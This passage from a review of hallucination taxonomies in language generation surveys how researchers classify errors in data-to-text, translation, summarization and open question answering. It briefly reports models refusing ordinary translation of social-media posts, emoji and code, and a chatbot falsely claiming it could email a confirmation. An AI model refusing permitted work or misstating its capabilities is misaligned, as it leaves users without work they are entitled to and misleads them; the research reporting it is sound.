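Human annotators also disagree about what counts as an error. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) reports that annotators disagreed on whether "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" was an error, because some take "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. The researchers tried adding a glossary, but annotators who thought they already knew the word might not look it up.

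A third difficulty is that many useful statements are probable but not certain. Suppose the data list a basketball game as a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies without naming the city, and a system writes that the teams played in Memphis. That is very likely true, but the data don't guarantee it, because the league holds a few games elsewhere. A strict comparison with the input would always count the statement as an error. Thomson and colleagues count it as an error only if the game took place somewhere else. They argue that such inferences provide much of the value that a written summary adds to a table. In medical reports, where a wrong guess could be dangerous, they suggest adding a word such as "probably".

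Van Deemter ran into the same problem in a pilot study of advertisements, where some of the added information was very likely but not certain. Other additions were praise, such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere". He encouraged annotators to accept these, since a dissatisfied customer could hardly prove them false in court. He acknowledges that annotators are then judging whether the output is likely to be true, rather than whether it follows from the input.

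### True but misleading statements

A statement can also follow from the source and still mislead the reader. In Thomson and Reiter's basketball example, Isaiah Thomas did score 15 points, so a comparison with the table would find no error, but the wording implies that he played for the wrong team.

Such context errors were rare in the 2020 study, making up 19 of the 418 errors. Reiter retold the example in 2025 in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* and argued for a wider definition, under which any statement that leads the reader to believe something false counts as a hallucination, even if it is literally true.

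Reiter's proposal fits what readers need, but it makes annotation harder. Besides comparing two texts, annotators have to guess what a typical reader would conclude, and their guesses may differ.

*Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024) offers some evidence of this. It sorts errors into four categories: statements that contradict the data, statements the data can't settle, misleading statements and other problems. In its example of a misleading statement, a phone comes in black, blue and grey, and the output contains the phrase "is available in black color". That is true, but it suggests that black is the only choice.

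Crowd workers and GPT-4 then applied these labels to the output of several language models. The workers marked 10.1% of the words as contradicting the data, and GPT-4 gave about 40% of those words the same label. The workers marked 2.2% of the words as misleading, and GPT-4 gave only about 5% of those the same label. Neither is a perfect judge, and marking single words makes agreement look worse than it would for whole statements, but they still agreed far less often about what was misleading than about what was contradictory.

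Van Deemter also wants the program or annotator to go beyond literal meaning and interpret each sentence in context before comparing it with the input, so that "wall-to-wall sunshine" in a weather report doesn't count as a claim about walls. He suggests that a formal logic of beliefs and intentions could describe withheld information and half-truths.

### Does the output have to express everything?

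Van Deemter concludes that his analysis applies in full if and only if the system's task is to express all the information in its input. The restaurant task meets this condition and translation comes close, but summarization doesn't meet it. A summary should follow from the document, but the document shouldn't follow from the summary, because a summary is meant to leave most things out. His analysis would therefore put every good summary in class 1, "too weak".

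This condition is stricter than it needs to be. Dušek and Kasner note that their two-way check still works when a system should express only some of the facts, as long as someone specifies which ones. If a user wants to know only what kind of food the restaurant serves, "x is an Italian restaurant" is a complete answer.

The selected facts shouldn't replace the input altogether, though. If the system adds that the restaurant is affordable, the selection doesn't support this but the full input does. It makes more sense to check support against the full input *I* and completeness against the selected facts *S*:

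*I* ⊨ *O* and *O* ⊨ *S*

With this change, the two-way analysis also works for a summary if people can agree on a list of what it must contain. A hospital might require every discharge summary to mention the patient's allergies and current medication. No such list exists for a basketball report. Thomson and colleagues point out that writers can tell the story of a game correctly in many ways, and that 300 words can't convey a thousand data points. An annotator can still check whether the report follows from the data, but has no fixed standard for what it should have included.

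In another respect, van Deemter's condition isn't strict enough. Dušek and Kasner's restaurant descriptions were supposed to express every fact in the input, but their program still had trouble with "cheap". A basketball report could likewise include every number in the table but mislead readers about which team Thomas played for.

When a user asks an open question, there may be no input *I* to compare the answer with, and van Deemter writes that it would be hard to say what input such an answer expresses. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, concludes that researchers need to rethink the definition of hallucination for these answers, which often depend on world knowledge.

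## Translation and summarization once general-purpose models do them

The old error categories should hold up best where the task is the same and only the system has changed. A general-purpose model that translates a sentence or summarizes a conversation still receives a source, and an annotator can still compare the output with it.

Translation researchers mostly used their own types of hallucination, although accounts of hallucination often treat intrinsic and extrinsic errors as the shared vocabulary of all these tasks. They asked whether a small change to the input made a system break down, and whether its output was related to the source sentence. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) notes that the field had no "canonical" taxonomy, only overlapping definitions.

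### Translation's own types

Lee and colleagues proposed a test for *hallucinations under perturbation* in 2018. A system has this fault if it translates a sentence acceptably but produces something wildly different after a slight change, such as an extra word at the beginning. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, detected such cases with two thresholds:

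B(y′, y) > 0.09 and B(ỹ, y′) < 0.01

Here y is a human translation, y′ is the system's translation of the original sentence, and ỹ is its translation of the altered one. B is an adjusted version of BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first condition excludes sentences that the system couldn't translate even before they were altered, though the threshold of 0.09 is low. The second requires the new translation to have almost nothing in common with the old one. In an example from *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), a sentence about Republicans Abroad not holding a similar election was translated into Chinese as a notice about moderators' right to delete comments.

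Raunak and colleagues suspected that these failures come from memorized sentences. They trained ten German–English systems on different random parts of the same data. For each sentence, they measured how much better the systems trained on it translated it than the systems that were not. They then put common words in front of the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 others. This caused hallucinations for 51 of the memorized sentences and one of the others. When they used a cruder measure of memorization, which counted only exact matches with the human translation, it caused hallucinations for eight of the memorized sentences and four of the others.

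*Natural* hallucinations occur without tampering. Raunak and colleagues divided them into *detached* output, which is fluent but unrelated to the source, and *oscillatory* output, which repeats itself. One of their systems translated a German sentence about rigorous controls as "blood alone moves the wheel of history". Another sentence, about a year's production of 30 million pizzas, became a rambling statement about the US that kept repeating the words "has been in the". Raunak and colleagues left out translations that are too short and copies of the source, both of which Lee and colleagues had discussed as hallucinations.

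These types helped somewhat in identifying causes. Raunak and colleagues added about 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to 160,000 good ones in four patterns, and trained a system on each mixture. In one pattern, many different German sentences were paired with the same few English sentences. The resulting system translated a sentence about an unpleasant situation as one about a football player's victory, a detached hallucination. In another pattern, a few German sentences were each paired with a thousand different English ones, and the resulting system translated the same test sentence into repetitive text about the US. The researchers concluded that particular kinds of bad training data can produce particular types of hallucination.

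Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, searched for these errors under ordinary conditions. They trained a German–English system, had it translate 1.3 million sentences it hadn't seen, and used several automatic detectors to select 3,415 suspicious translations for professional translators to check. The translators judged 2,048 correct and found ordinary errors in 1,073. Only 294 were hallucinations: 86 oscillatory, 118 fully detached and 90 "strongly detached", meaning that the translation still reflected part of the source. In one strongly detached translation, a complaint about expensive bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station."

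The boundary of the category is slightly imprecise. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, which uses the released annotations, counts 323 hallucinations and 1,044 lesser errors. Since the total is the same, 29 translations seem to have moved from one group to the other.

Oscillation is easy to define for a program. The detector finds the most repeated four-word sequence in the translation and flags the translation if this sequence occurs at least two more times than the most repeated one in the source. All 32 translations it flagged were oscillatory, but it missed 54 others. For hallucinations in general, the best detector that didn't need a human translation was the system's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the words it wrote. The researchers also had the system generate several alternatives whenever the detector flagged a translation, and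 used a scoring program to pick the best. This raised the share of correct translations among the flagged ones from 33% to 85%.

Translation research took the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations from work on summarization. Ji and colleagues' survey classes its bookstore sentence, in which Michael becomes Jerry, as an intrinsic hallucination, but *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* classes a mistranslated name as an ordinary error, because the system did translate that part of the source, though wrongly.

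### The same tests on ChatGPT

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to more than 100 translation directions, such as English to Tamil or Greek to Turkish. The paper tested the M2M models, three translation-only systems with 418 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs in 100 languages. It also tested ChatGPT and SMaLL100, a compact system trained to imitate the largest M2M model.

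The old error types still worked well for translation-only systems. Natural hallucinations were almost absent in translations between English and languages with plenty of training text. For languages with little training text, the M2M models hallucinated in 11% to 15% of translations on average, but the medians were below 3%, so a few languages accounted for most of the total. Detached output was more common in these languages, while oscillation was more common in others. The two types also called for different remedies, since replacing a failed M2M model with another corrected oscillatory output more often than detached output. The researchers attribute this to the models' shared training data, where they found sentences identical to some of the offensive text in the detached translations.

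The researchers had to leave ChatGPT out of this comparison because their detector for detached output needs access to the model's internals, which OpenAI doesn't provide. The detector measures how much each word of a translation depended on the source. Any reader can see this type of error, but measuring it on a large scale required that access.

The perturbation test needs only a system's output, so it could be used on ChatGPT. The researchers took sentences that every system translated with a BLEU score above 9 (on a scale of 0 to 100), kept the best 20%, and introduced spelling mistakes, capital letters or an extra word at the beginning. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it scored below 3. The table gives the average hallucination rate for translations from English into 31 languages.

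| System | Little training text (7 languages) | Medium (19) | Plenty (5) | Implied number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.213 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 21 |
| M2M, 418 million parameters | 0.261 | 0.140 | 0 | 54 |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 0.083 | 0.035 | 0 | 15 |
| M2M, 12 billion | 0.296 | 0.017 | 0 | 29 |
| ChatGPT | 0.059 | 0.183 | 0 | 47 |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. The best 20% of the 2,009 test sentences is about 402 sentences. Applying three kinds of change to each would give about 1,206 altered sentences per language, so one failure is a rate of 0.083%. On that basis, ChatGPT failed 47 times in about 37,000 attempts, and 42 of those failures were in the middle group of languages. These counts are too small to give the ranking of the systems much weight.

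The failures differed more clearly in kind than in rate. Guerreiro and colleagues report that ChatGPT's hallucinations were often translations into the wrong language, extra text, or failed attempts to translate, though they don't count each kind separately in their main results. Asked for Vietnamese, it replied in Vietnamese that the sentence was English and so couldn't be translated. Asked for Lithuanian, it translated the instruction to translate and left the sentence in English. Asked for Bengali, it gave a poor translation, then repeated it in Latin letters. It produced no oscillatory output in this test.

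Detachment, where the output is unrelated to the source, still occurs in general-purpose models. When asked to translate into Croatian a sentence about the use of Italian and Latin, ChatGPT wrote instead about "mysterious figures who hide behind the Spartacist Alliance". An annotator in 2021 could easily have labelled this error as detachment.

The other faults fit the types badly. Suppose a model translates a sentence perfectly into French when the user wanted Vietnamese. The result shares almost no words with the Vietnamese translation, so it falls below the threshold for a hallucination, even though every statement in it agrees with the source. A refusal also scores close to zero, though it makes no claim about the source. For translation-only systems, very low overlap was a reasonable sign of detachment. Human annotators checked 223 flagged translations in ten languages and confirmed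 that 194 (87%) contained text detached from the source. But that figure combines all the systems, so it doesn't show how well the threshold works for ChatGPT.

Asking ChatGPT again usually solved the problem. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures happened by chance, not because the model was unable to translate the sentence. The published version of the study adds GPT-4, which had no failures on newer test sentences from 2021 and 2022, while ChatGPT still sometimes returned an apology saying it couldn't translate into Russian. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) trains the model to avoid bad translations, because detecting and redoing them adds cost and delay for every user.

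### Refusals, alternatives and comments

By 2024, general-purpose models regularly entered the annual WMT translation competition. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined eight of these models' submissions for eight language pairs. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find three kinds of unusual output: refusals to translate, several alternative translations, and translations with added comments. A manual check confirmed about 90% of the flagged cases.

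Refusals were the most common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly refused text it treated as harmful or copyrighted, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large tended to refuse web addresses, emoji and code. Some models returned nothing. Social media posts accounted for 68% of the refusals and news for only 3%, so a test on news articles, the usual material in earlier research, would have missed nearly all of them.

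Alternatives made up 83% of the remaining cases, mostly when the source was short and lacked context. For example, an English "you" without context could be "du" or "Sie" in German, depending on how well the speakers know each other. A model that offers both and explains the difference may help a user more than one that guesses without saying so.

The professional annotators who scored the competition had no category for any of this. They followed the scheme Freitag and colleagues had used and labelled the unusual German outputs mostly as additions, omissions or "non-translation". These labels carried penalties of 5 to 25 points, so one model could be penalised five times as heavily as another for similar behaviour.

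Refusals and comments were enough to change the results. With all segments included, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 2.20 penalty points per German segment, against 1.58 for GPT-4, which almost never refused or commented. After Briakou and colleagues removed every segment that any model had refused or commented on, Gemini's average fell to 1.36 and GPT-4's was 1.59. Gemini and Claude moved from the second group to the top one, where the differences between models weren't statistically significant. On an automatic measure, Gemini was in the top group for two of the eight languages before the removal and six afterwards, although they removed less than 13% of the segments.

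Neither ranking is entirely right. Removing the segments hides real failures, such as refusals that leave the user without a translation, but keeping them penalizes a helpful note as if it were a mistranslation. Briakou and colleagues found that telling a model to "output the translation and nothing else" worked quite well, which suggests that some of these outputs came from a misunderstanding of the task.

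### Guesses in summaries of conversations

In summarization, the new difficulty was statements that the source suggests but does not confirm. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model, summarize everyday conversations from two standard datasets. Two linguists marked the spans that lacked evidence or distorted the conversation. One of the researchers then sorted these errors into types, together with errors that earlier studies had found in summaries by BART, a network trained specifically to summarize.

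Earlier studies of dialogue summaries had mostly sorted errors by grammatical role, with labels such as "pronoun error" and "negation error". Researchers later found that many errors made by language models didn't correspond to a particular part of speech, so they devised new error types.

The most important category is *circumstantial inference*. In one conversation, Greg asks Betsy to pick up Johnny because he has to work late, and she replies that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is the obvious reading, though neither speaker says it. Ferracane and colleagues explain such gaps by the conversational rule that people leave out what the listener already knows. Two parents don't need to tell each other whose child they are discussing.

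Neither definition of the old categories handles this case well. "Their son" is extrinsic under the contradiction definition, which gives it the same label as an invented surname. Under the origin definition, Maynez and colleagues accepted anything a reader could infer from the document, so the label depends on how certain an inference has to be. Another summary described a speaker called Peyton as the daughter of Cameron, who had called her "Honey". This inference is weaker because people also call their partners "Honey". Ferracane and colleagues point out that inferring diabetes from a doctor and patient's discussion of blood sugar matters much more than guessing at a family relationship.

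About 38% of the language models' errors were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% of BART's. The disappearance of other errors can't explain such a large rise. It would have required the total to fall by a factor of nearly 40, and 23% of GPT-4's summaries still contained an error. The distribution of the other types changed as well:

- Logical errors, such as events in the wrong order, fell from more than half of BART's errors to 17%.
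- Ungrammatical or nonsensical text disappeared from GPT-4's summaries. Alpaca still sometimes repeated its instructions.
- Referential errors, which link a word or action to the wrong person, were about as common as before. In BART's summaries 95% of them were confusions over what a pronoun or noun referred to. In the language models' summaries, 58% attributed a statement or other information to the wrong source.

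An error type can keep its name and frequency while the mistakes it covers change, as happened with referential errors. A remedy designed for BART's confused pronouns might do little for a model that reports a statement correctly but attributes it to the wrong speaker. These shares call for caution because only one person assigned the types, so the study has no measure of agreement on them.

Automatic detectors also had more trouble with the newer summaries. ChatGPT, asked whether a summary was consistent with its conversation, had a balanced accuracy of 73% on summaries from the older systems and 60% on those from the language models. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on good and bad summaries, so guessing gives 50%.) A version with a separate prompt for each error type, plus a few examples, reached 76% and 70%. The improvement was greatest for the kind of summary that the old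 error types described worst, which is a practical reason to revise them. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* had already found that, in news summaries, the mix of errors differs between generations of systems, and that a detector that works on one generation may not work on the next.

### Additions that readers may welcome

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases its labels partly on readers' judgments. It labels an unsupported statement *benign* if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning backs it up and a reader would accept it, *questionable* if people would disagree about whether it is a hallucination, and *unwanted* otherwise. It uses intrinsic and extrinsic only as subdivisions of "unwanted", and an extrinsic error must now also be untrue, much as in Cao and Wang's scheme.

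Ten models each summarized the same 66 passages, and eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination, labelled the 660 summaries. The researchers had chosen passages on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the rates below are far higher than in ordinary use.

The ranking of models depended on which labels counted. GPT-4o had the fewest summaries with an unwanted hallucination (39%), followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo (44%). When questionable and benign statements also counted, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the fewest flagged summaries (62%), and GPT-4o had 66%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from fourth place to a tie for seventh, near the bottom, because the worst fault in 21% of its summaries was a benign addition. Someone who wants background information might prefer Claude because of those additions.

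Annotators found the finer labels hard to apply. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic related to kappa), was 0.75 when only clearly consistent and clearly unwanted summaries counted. It fell to 0.68 when benign cases were grouped with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third class. These values were measured after annotators discussed their disagreements; before that, agreement in some batches was as low as zero. Bao and colleagues see the fall as proof that borderline cases are subjective and need their own labels, but they also concede that the taxonomy needs more work. Annotators are unlikely to agree on when to use a label that means people disagree about the case.

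None of the twelve detectors tested did much better than guessing, and the best had a balanced accuracy of 58%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) has since reported 84% on the same collection for OpenAI's o3-mini model with a prompting method called FaithJudge. Much of the gain came from the prompting, since GPT-4o reached 79.5% with this method, compared with 56% in the original study.

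### Which types emptied and which survived

An error category can lose its purpose because the error becomes rare, even if the category's definition is sound. The clearest case is oscillation, which was easy to define and detect, and which a program could count in any language. General-purpose models now produce very little of it. Ungrammatical summaries have also become rare.

The categories of detached translations and misattributed statements still apply to general-purpose models, because any system that works from a source can depart from it or mix up its contents. The category of intrinsic errors in summaries still applies for the same reason. The extrinsic category remained useful only after researchers excluded additions that are true or welcome.

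Most of the faults that existing categories didn't cover were failures to do the task as intended, such as refusing, answering in the wrong language, translating the instruction or offering three versions instead of one. Annotators can't identify these faults by comparing the source and output unless they also know what the user requested. Circumstantial inference, by contrast, was always possible, but BART did it too rarely for anyone to need a name for it.

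Much of this evidence comes from models from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. According to *Recovered in Translation* (2026), studies have found that leading language models outperform both Google Translate and DeepL in every language pair tested. On a benchmark of realistic translation tasks in *Hy-MT3* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.5 out of 100, and the best of the paper's new translation models scored 91.3. The same study measures how well models follow translation instructions as a separate skill, on its own benchmark, where its best model scored 91.0 on simple instructions and 79.7 on complex ones.

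Researchers also continue to invent and adapt error categories for tasks with a source text. *Halluverse-M^3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts hallucinations by how much of the text is wrong: a single name or other item, a relation between items, or a whole sentence. These categories don't require guessing where the material came from, and they apply to both question answering and dialogue summaries in several languages. Models detected errors in answers more easily than in dialogue summaries, and even the strongest models had difficulty with whole-sentence errors.

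The translation types remain in use for languages with little training text, but their meaning has changed. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala–English translation, divides hallucinations into "detached" and "fluent" ones. It uses "fluent" for subtle errors such as a reversed meaning, whereas in 2021 fluency was a feature of detached hallucinations. The researchers create examples of strongly detached output by swapping a name or changing a number in a correct translation. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) had classed a mistranslated name as an ordinary error, not a hallucination. The two studies' counts of "strongly detached" translations therefore can't be compared, even though both use the term for the same task.

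## Answers that have no source text

In translation and summarization, annotators can check the output against a source text. Many questions people ask a general-purpose model come without one. If a user asks where people smoke more on average than in Russia, the whole input is one sentence, and nothing in it can confirm or refute the reply.

The argument against using the old categories here has four steps:

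1. Whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on how it relates to a source.
2. The labels give a clear result only if there is one source, annotators know which one it is, and it counts as correct for the task.
3. The extrinsic label marks a fault only if the system should add nothing to the source.
4. An open question comes with no such source, and the person asking it wants information that the question doesn't contain.

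When an answer has no source text, nearly every claim in it is extrinsic, whether true or false. "Paris" and "Lyon" are both extrinsic replies to "What is the capital of France?" The origin definition treats every unsupported span as a hallucination, so it counts even the correct reply, "Paris", as one.

Maynez and colleagues wrote their definition for tasks such as summarization. They set aside open-ended generation, in which a system continues a text, because it "requires the model to hallucinate text". Later researchers applied the labels to a kind of task that the study had excluded.

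### Looking for a substitute source

The argument depends mostly on whether something else can replace the missing source text. Researchers have tried using the prompt, facts about the world, and the pages a search returns.

*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) treats the whole prompt as the source text, including any worked examples or retrieved passages. Some errors still count as intrinsic under this definition. If a user mentions her two children and the reply refers to all three of them, the reply contradicts the prompt. But if she gives the wrong year for an election and the model corrects her, the correction also contradicts the prompt, and an annotator following the definition would have to mark it as an intrinsic hallucination. The survey accepts that extrinsic output isn't necessarily wrong, but calls it undesirable to some degree because it can't be verified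 from the prompt. That objection would apply to any answer to an open question that adds information.

According to Ji and colleagues, research on question answering had mainly studied intrinsic hallucination, treating world knowledge as the source. Any false statement contradicts that source, so "intrinsic" just means "false". Only claims that nobody can settle, such as what Cleopatra ate on a particular morning, count as extrinsic. The split is as lopsided as before, but now most errors are intrinsic.

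Ji and colleagues used Wikipedia pages as the source for their question-answering examples. In one, a user typed "dow jones industrial average please?" and the system called the Dow Jones an index of 30 major US stock indexes. Wikipedia describes it as an index of 30 prominent companies, so they labelled the error intrinsic. In another, the system defined a Sadducee as a person who acts deceitfully. The Sadducees were a Jewish group in antiquity, so this answer is at least as wrong, but Ji and colleagues labelled it extrinsic because they couldn't verify it from the source documents. A fuller page, or a stricter reading of the same one, might have changed the label.

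Ji and colleagues also note that usually no single document contains the whole answer. A system retrieves several, and these may repeat, complete or contradict one another. An annotator can treat them as one long text if they agree, but if they conflict, an answer that agrees with one document contradicts another. Van Deemter's logical analysis doesn't help here, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the combined documents would support any answer.

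In a long conversation, the system's own earlier statements can serve as the source. Ji and colleagues suggest that self-contradiction is a kind of intrinsic hallucination, as when a chatbot gives one name in reply to "What is your name?" and another to "May I ask your name?" This works for a name, which the chatbot can choose freely, but less well for facts. In *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (2023), Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe the Mexican flag and then to write code that draws it. The description correctly mentioned three vertical bands, but the code drew horizontal ones, and the researchers labelled the drawing an intrinsic hallucination. If the description had been wrong and the drawing right, the drawing would still have contradicted the description.

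### When additions are welcome

Even when there is a good source, adding to it is a fault in some tasks and the purpose of others, such as writing a short story, where almost every sentence is an addition. Ji and colleagues report that researchers tolerate very few additions in summaries and in texts written from data, but more in conversation, where a reply should keep the user interested without repeating what either side has said. Some datasets for training chatbots supply a short character description, with lines such as "I like to ski". No description can cover everything, so the chatbot has to make up details such as the character's favourite food when a user asks.

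The examples that Bang and colleagues collected from ChatGPT show how much the task matters. They labelled all four of these additions extrinsic:

| Task | What the input contains | What ChatGPT added | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a news article | "Britain and five other countries" | The names of all six countries | True, and probably useful |
| Conversation about a film | The names of an actor and a writer | That the film is animated | True and harmless |
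| English–Korean translation | A doubt about whether diabetes can be cured | A mention of electrical nerve stimulation | Spoils the translation |
| Train enquiry | Departure times | Fares of £10 to £30 and a travel time | May mislead a customer |

The label covers both a helpful explanation and an invented fare. To tell them apart, an annotator has to know what the user wanted and whether the addition is true, but the definition includes neither criterion.

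*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) defines extrinsic hallucination as content that doesn't contradict the reference but is unnecessary for the task, such as extra facts in the answer to a factual question. By this definition, "Paris" is no longer a hallucination, because it is what the user asked for. "Lyon" isn't unnecessary either, so it can only be an intrinsic hallucination, which requires a reference to contradict. The paper credits its definition to Ji and colleagues, whose own definition depends only on whether the source supports or contradicts a claim. A claim can be unsupported but necessary, or supported but unnecessary, so the two definitions identify different errors.

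### What the first tests of ChatGPT found

Bang and colleagues carried out one of the earliest broad evaluations of ChatGPT. The model had no API yet, so they used its website and tested only 30 to 200 examples per task. They adopted the contradiction definition and reported that extrinsic hallucinations were common, while intrinsic ones were "barely found", with none in the summaries.

Later in 2023, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues cited this result in *Through the Lens of Core Competency* and concluded that extrinsic hallucination is the greatest concern for large language models. The evidence was too weak to support that conclusion. The summarization test used only 50 news articles, and even if none of the 50 summaries contained an intrinsic error, the true rate could still be about 6%. In question answering, a short question contains very little for an answer to contradict, so intrinsic errors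 are scarce there partly by definition. *HALoGEN* later found that intrinsic errors still made up most of the hallucinations in the better models' summaries.

Some of the labels were also hard to apply consistently. In one prompt, Jason loves his wife, Gabrielle, and has a daughter, Alma. When asked how Alma is related to Gabrielle, ChatGPT answered "stepdaughter", but the expected answer was "daughter". Bang and colleagues label this mistake intrinsic in their table of examples and extrinsic in their discussion, both times because the prompt never mentions a step-relationship. Extrinsic fits their definition better, because the prompt leaves open whether Gabrielle is Alma's mother. The expected answer is extrinsic for the same reason, although it is the more likely guess and is marked correct in the dataset.

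The problem was different for the question about smoking, which ChatGPT answered with a list of countries and percentages, such as 55.2% of adults in Indonesia. Bang and colleagues compared the figures with World Bank statistics, found that some were wrong, and labelled the error extrinsic. They used the statistics to decide that the answer was false but the question to decide the type of error, so correct percentages would have been labelled extrinsic too.

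An early version of the paper describes a chatbot that booked a train and then offered to email the confirmation, although it couldn't send email. Bang and colleagues listed this false statement about what the system could do as a hallucination, without calling it intrinsic or extrinsic.

### How much a label tells the reader

Information theory offers a way to measure what these labels lose when almost all of them are the same. If a share *p* of the labels is intrinsic and the rest are extrinsic, one label gives a reader who already knows these shares an average of

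H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. H is 1 if the two labels are equally common and 0 if only one of them ever occurs.

The best summarizer in Maynez and colleagues' study had 530 intrinsic and 1,520 extrinsic spans, so p, the intrinsic share, is about 0.26 and the entropy H is about 0.82 bits. The same calculation gives 0.89 bits for the copying network (625 intrinsic and 1,424 extrinsic spans) and 0.56 bits for the BBC journalists (276 and 1,807).

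For open questions, if 2% of the labelled claims contradict something in the question and the other 98% are extrinsic, H is 0.14 bits, about a sixth of the figure for the summarizer. The 2% and 98% shares are invented, but they fit the argument that almost everything in such an answer goes beyond the question.

H measures only how varied the labels are. It matters more whether a label helps a reader predict that a claim is false. Labels assigned by coin toss would have an H of one full bit, but they would be useless for this. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are false, including all 20 of the intrinsic ones. The other 180 false claims are among the 980 extrinsic ones, so 18% of the extrinsic claims are false. A reader who knew only that 20% of all the claims were false would learn almost nothing from hearing that a particular claim is extrinsic. The reader's uncertainty about whether a claim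 is true averages 0.72 bits, and the label removes about 0.05 bits of that.

In 2020 the extrinsic label was a much better sign that a claim was false, because most of the summarizers' additions were false. When a model answers most questions correctly, most of its extrinsic claims are true, so the label no longer indicates a likely error.

### The same mistake under opposite labels

Researchers gave opposite labels to the same mistake because they chose different sources. In 2022, Ji and colleagues associated question answering with intrinsic errors. A year later, the ChatGPT study, which involved several of the same researchers, called the false smoking figures extrinsic. *HalluLens* (2025) also uses short factual questions based on Wikipedia to test for extrinsic hallucination, but it checks answers against the model's presumed training data.

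OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) introduced a different pair of terms. A *closed-domain* hallucination occurs when someone instructs the model to use only the information in a given context and it makes up something extra. The card's example is a summary with information that wasn't in the article. An *open-domain* hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to any particular input.

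The terms "closed-domain" and "open-domain" avoid some of these problems because they depend on the task. An addition is a closed-domain error only if the user told the model not to add anything, and an open-domain claim is an error only if it is false, so the correct answer "Paris" doesn't count as one. But the definitions don't address a summary that contradicts its article without adding anything, or a user who supplies a report and wants the model to add background from elsewhere.

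OpenAI tested the two kinds of error separately. For closed-domain errors, it used human judges and GPT-4 as an automatic judge. For open-domain errors, it had to build a reference before it could count them. It collected real responses that people had flagged as not factual, reviewed them, and compiled a set of correct facts where possible. The released version of GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. The two tests used different material, so these results don't establish which kind of error is easier to prevent.

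Zhuang and colleagues then merged the two vocabularies by equating intrinsic with closed-domain and extrinsic with open-domain, and treated this as the usual classification. The table shows each scheme's labels for two simple mistakes.

| Scheme | A false answer to an open question | A summary adds a fact that isn't in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues, 2020 | Not covered | Extrinsic |
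| Ji and colleagues, 2022 | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Bang and colleagues, 2023 | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Open-domain | Closed-domain |
| Zhuang and colleagues, 2023 | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |

The last row follows from Zhuang and colleagues' definition of an intrinsic hallucination as output that is unfaithful to a given context. An added fact is unfaithful, so it counts as intrinsic, although in 2020 it was the standard example of an extrinsic error. Anyone who reads that a model makes mostly extrinsic errors therefore needs to know which row the writer meant.

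### When the user supplies a document

A good argument for keeping the intrinsic and extrinsic categories is that people often give a general-purpose model a source document. Suppose a lawyer uploads a contract and asks for the notice period, and the model answers 60 days when the contract requires 30. The contract is a single text that everyone can identify, and it has authority because the question is about what it contains. The answer is therefore an intrinsic error under the contradiction definition, as it would have been in a summary from 2020.

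Researchers still distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination when a model is given a source text. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) tests for intrinsic hallucination with SQuAD-v2, a dataset of passages and questions in which half of the questions can't be answered from the passage. The paper also uses passages that contradict real-world knowledge to test whether a model relies on the passage or on what it learned in training. If the model is told to answer only from the passage, success on both tests is clearly defined as giving the passage's answer if there is one and declining otherwise.

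The labels are less reliable than the tests. If a model makes up an answer to a question that the passage doesn't address, it has usually added to the passage rather than contradicted it. The contradiction definition would make this error extrinsic, but *The Map of Misbelief* uses the dataset to test for intrinsic hallucination. An annotator can still judge whether the passage supports the answer, and the test depends mostly on that judgment.

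So the defence succeeds for questions about a document, but those are only part of what people ask. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* argues that reference-based tasks such as translation and summarization "poorly represent the LLM usage in the wild". Even a user who has supplied a document may ask something it can't answer. If the lawyer next asks whether 30 days is normal for this kind of contract, she wants the model to add outside knowledge. An annotator who kept using the contract as the source would mark every useful part of the answer as extrinsic.

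### Three references that disagree

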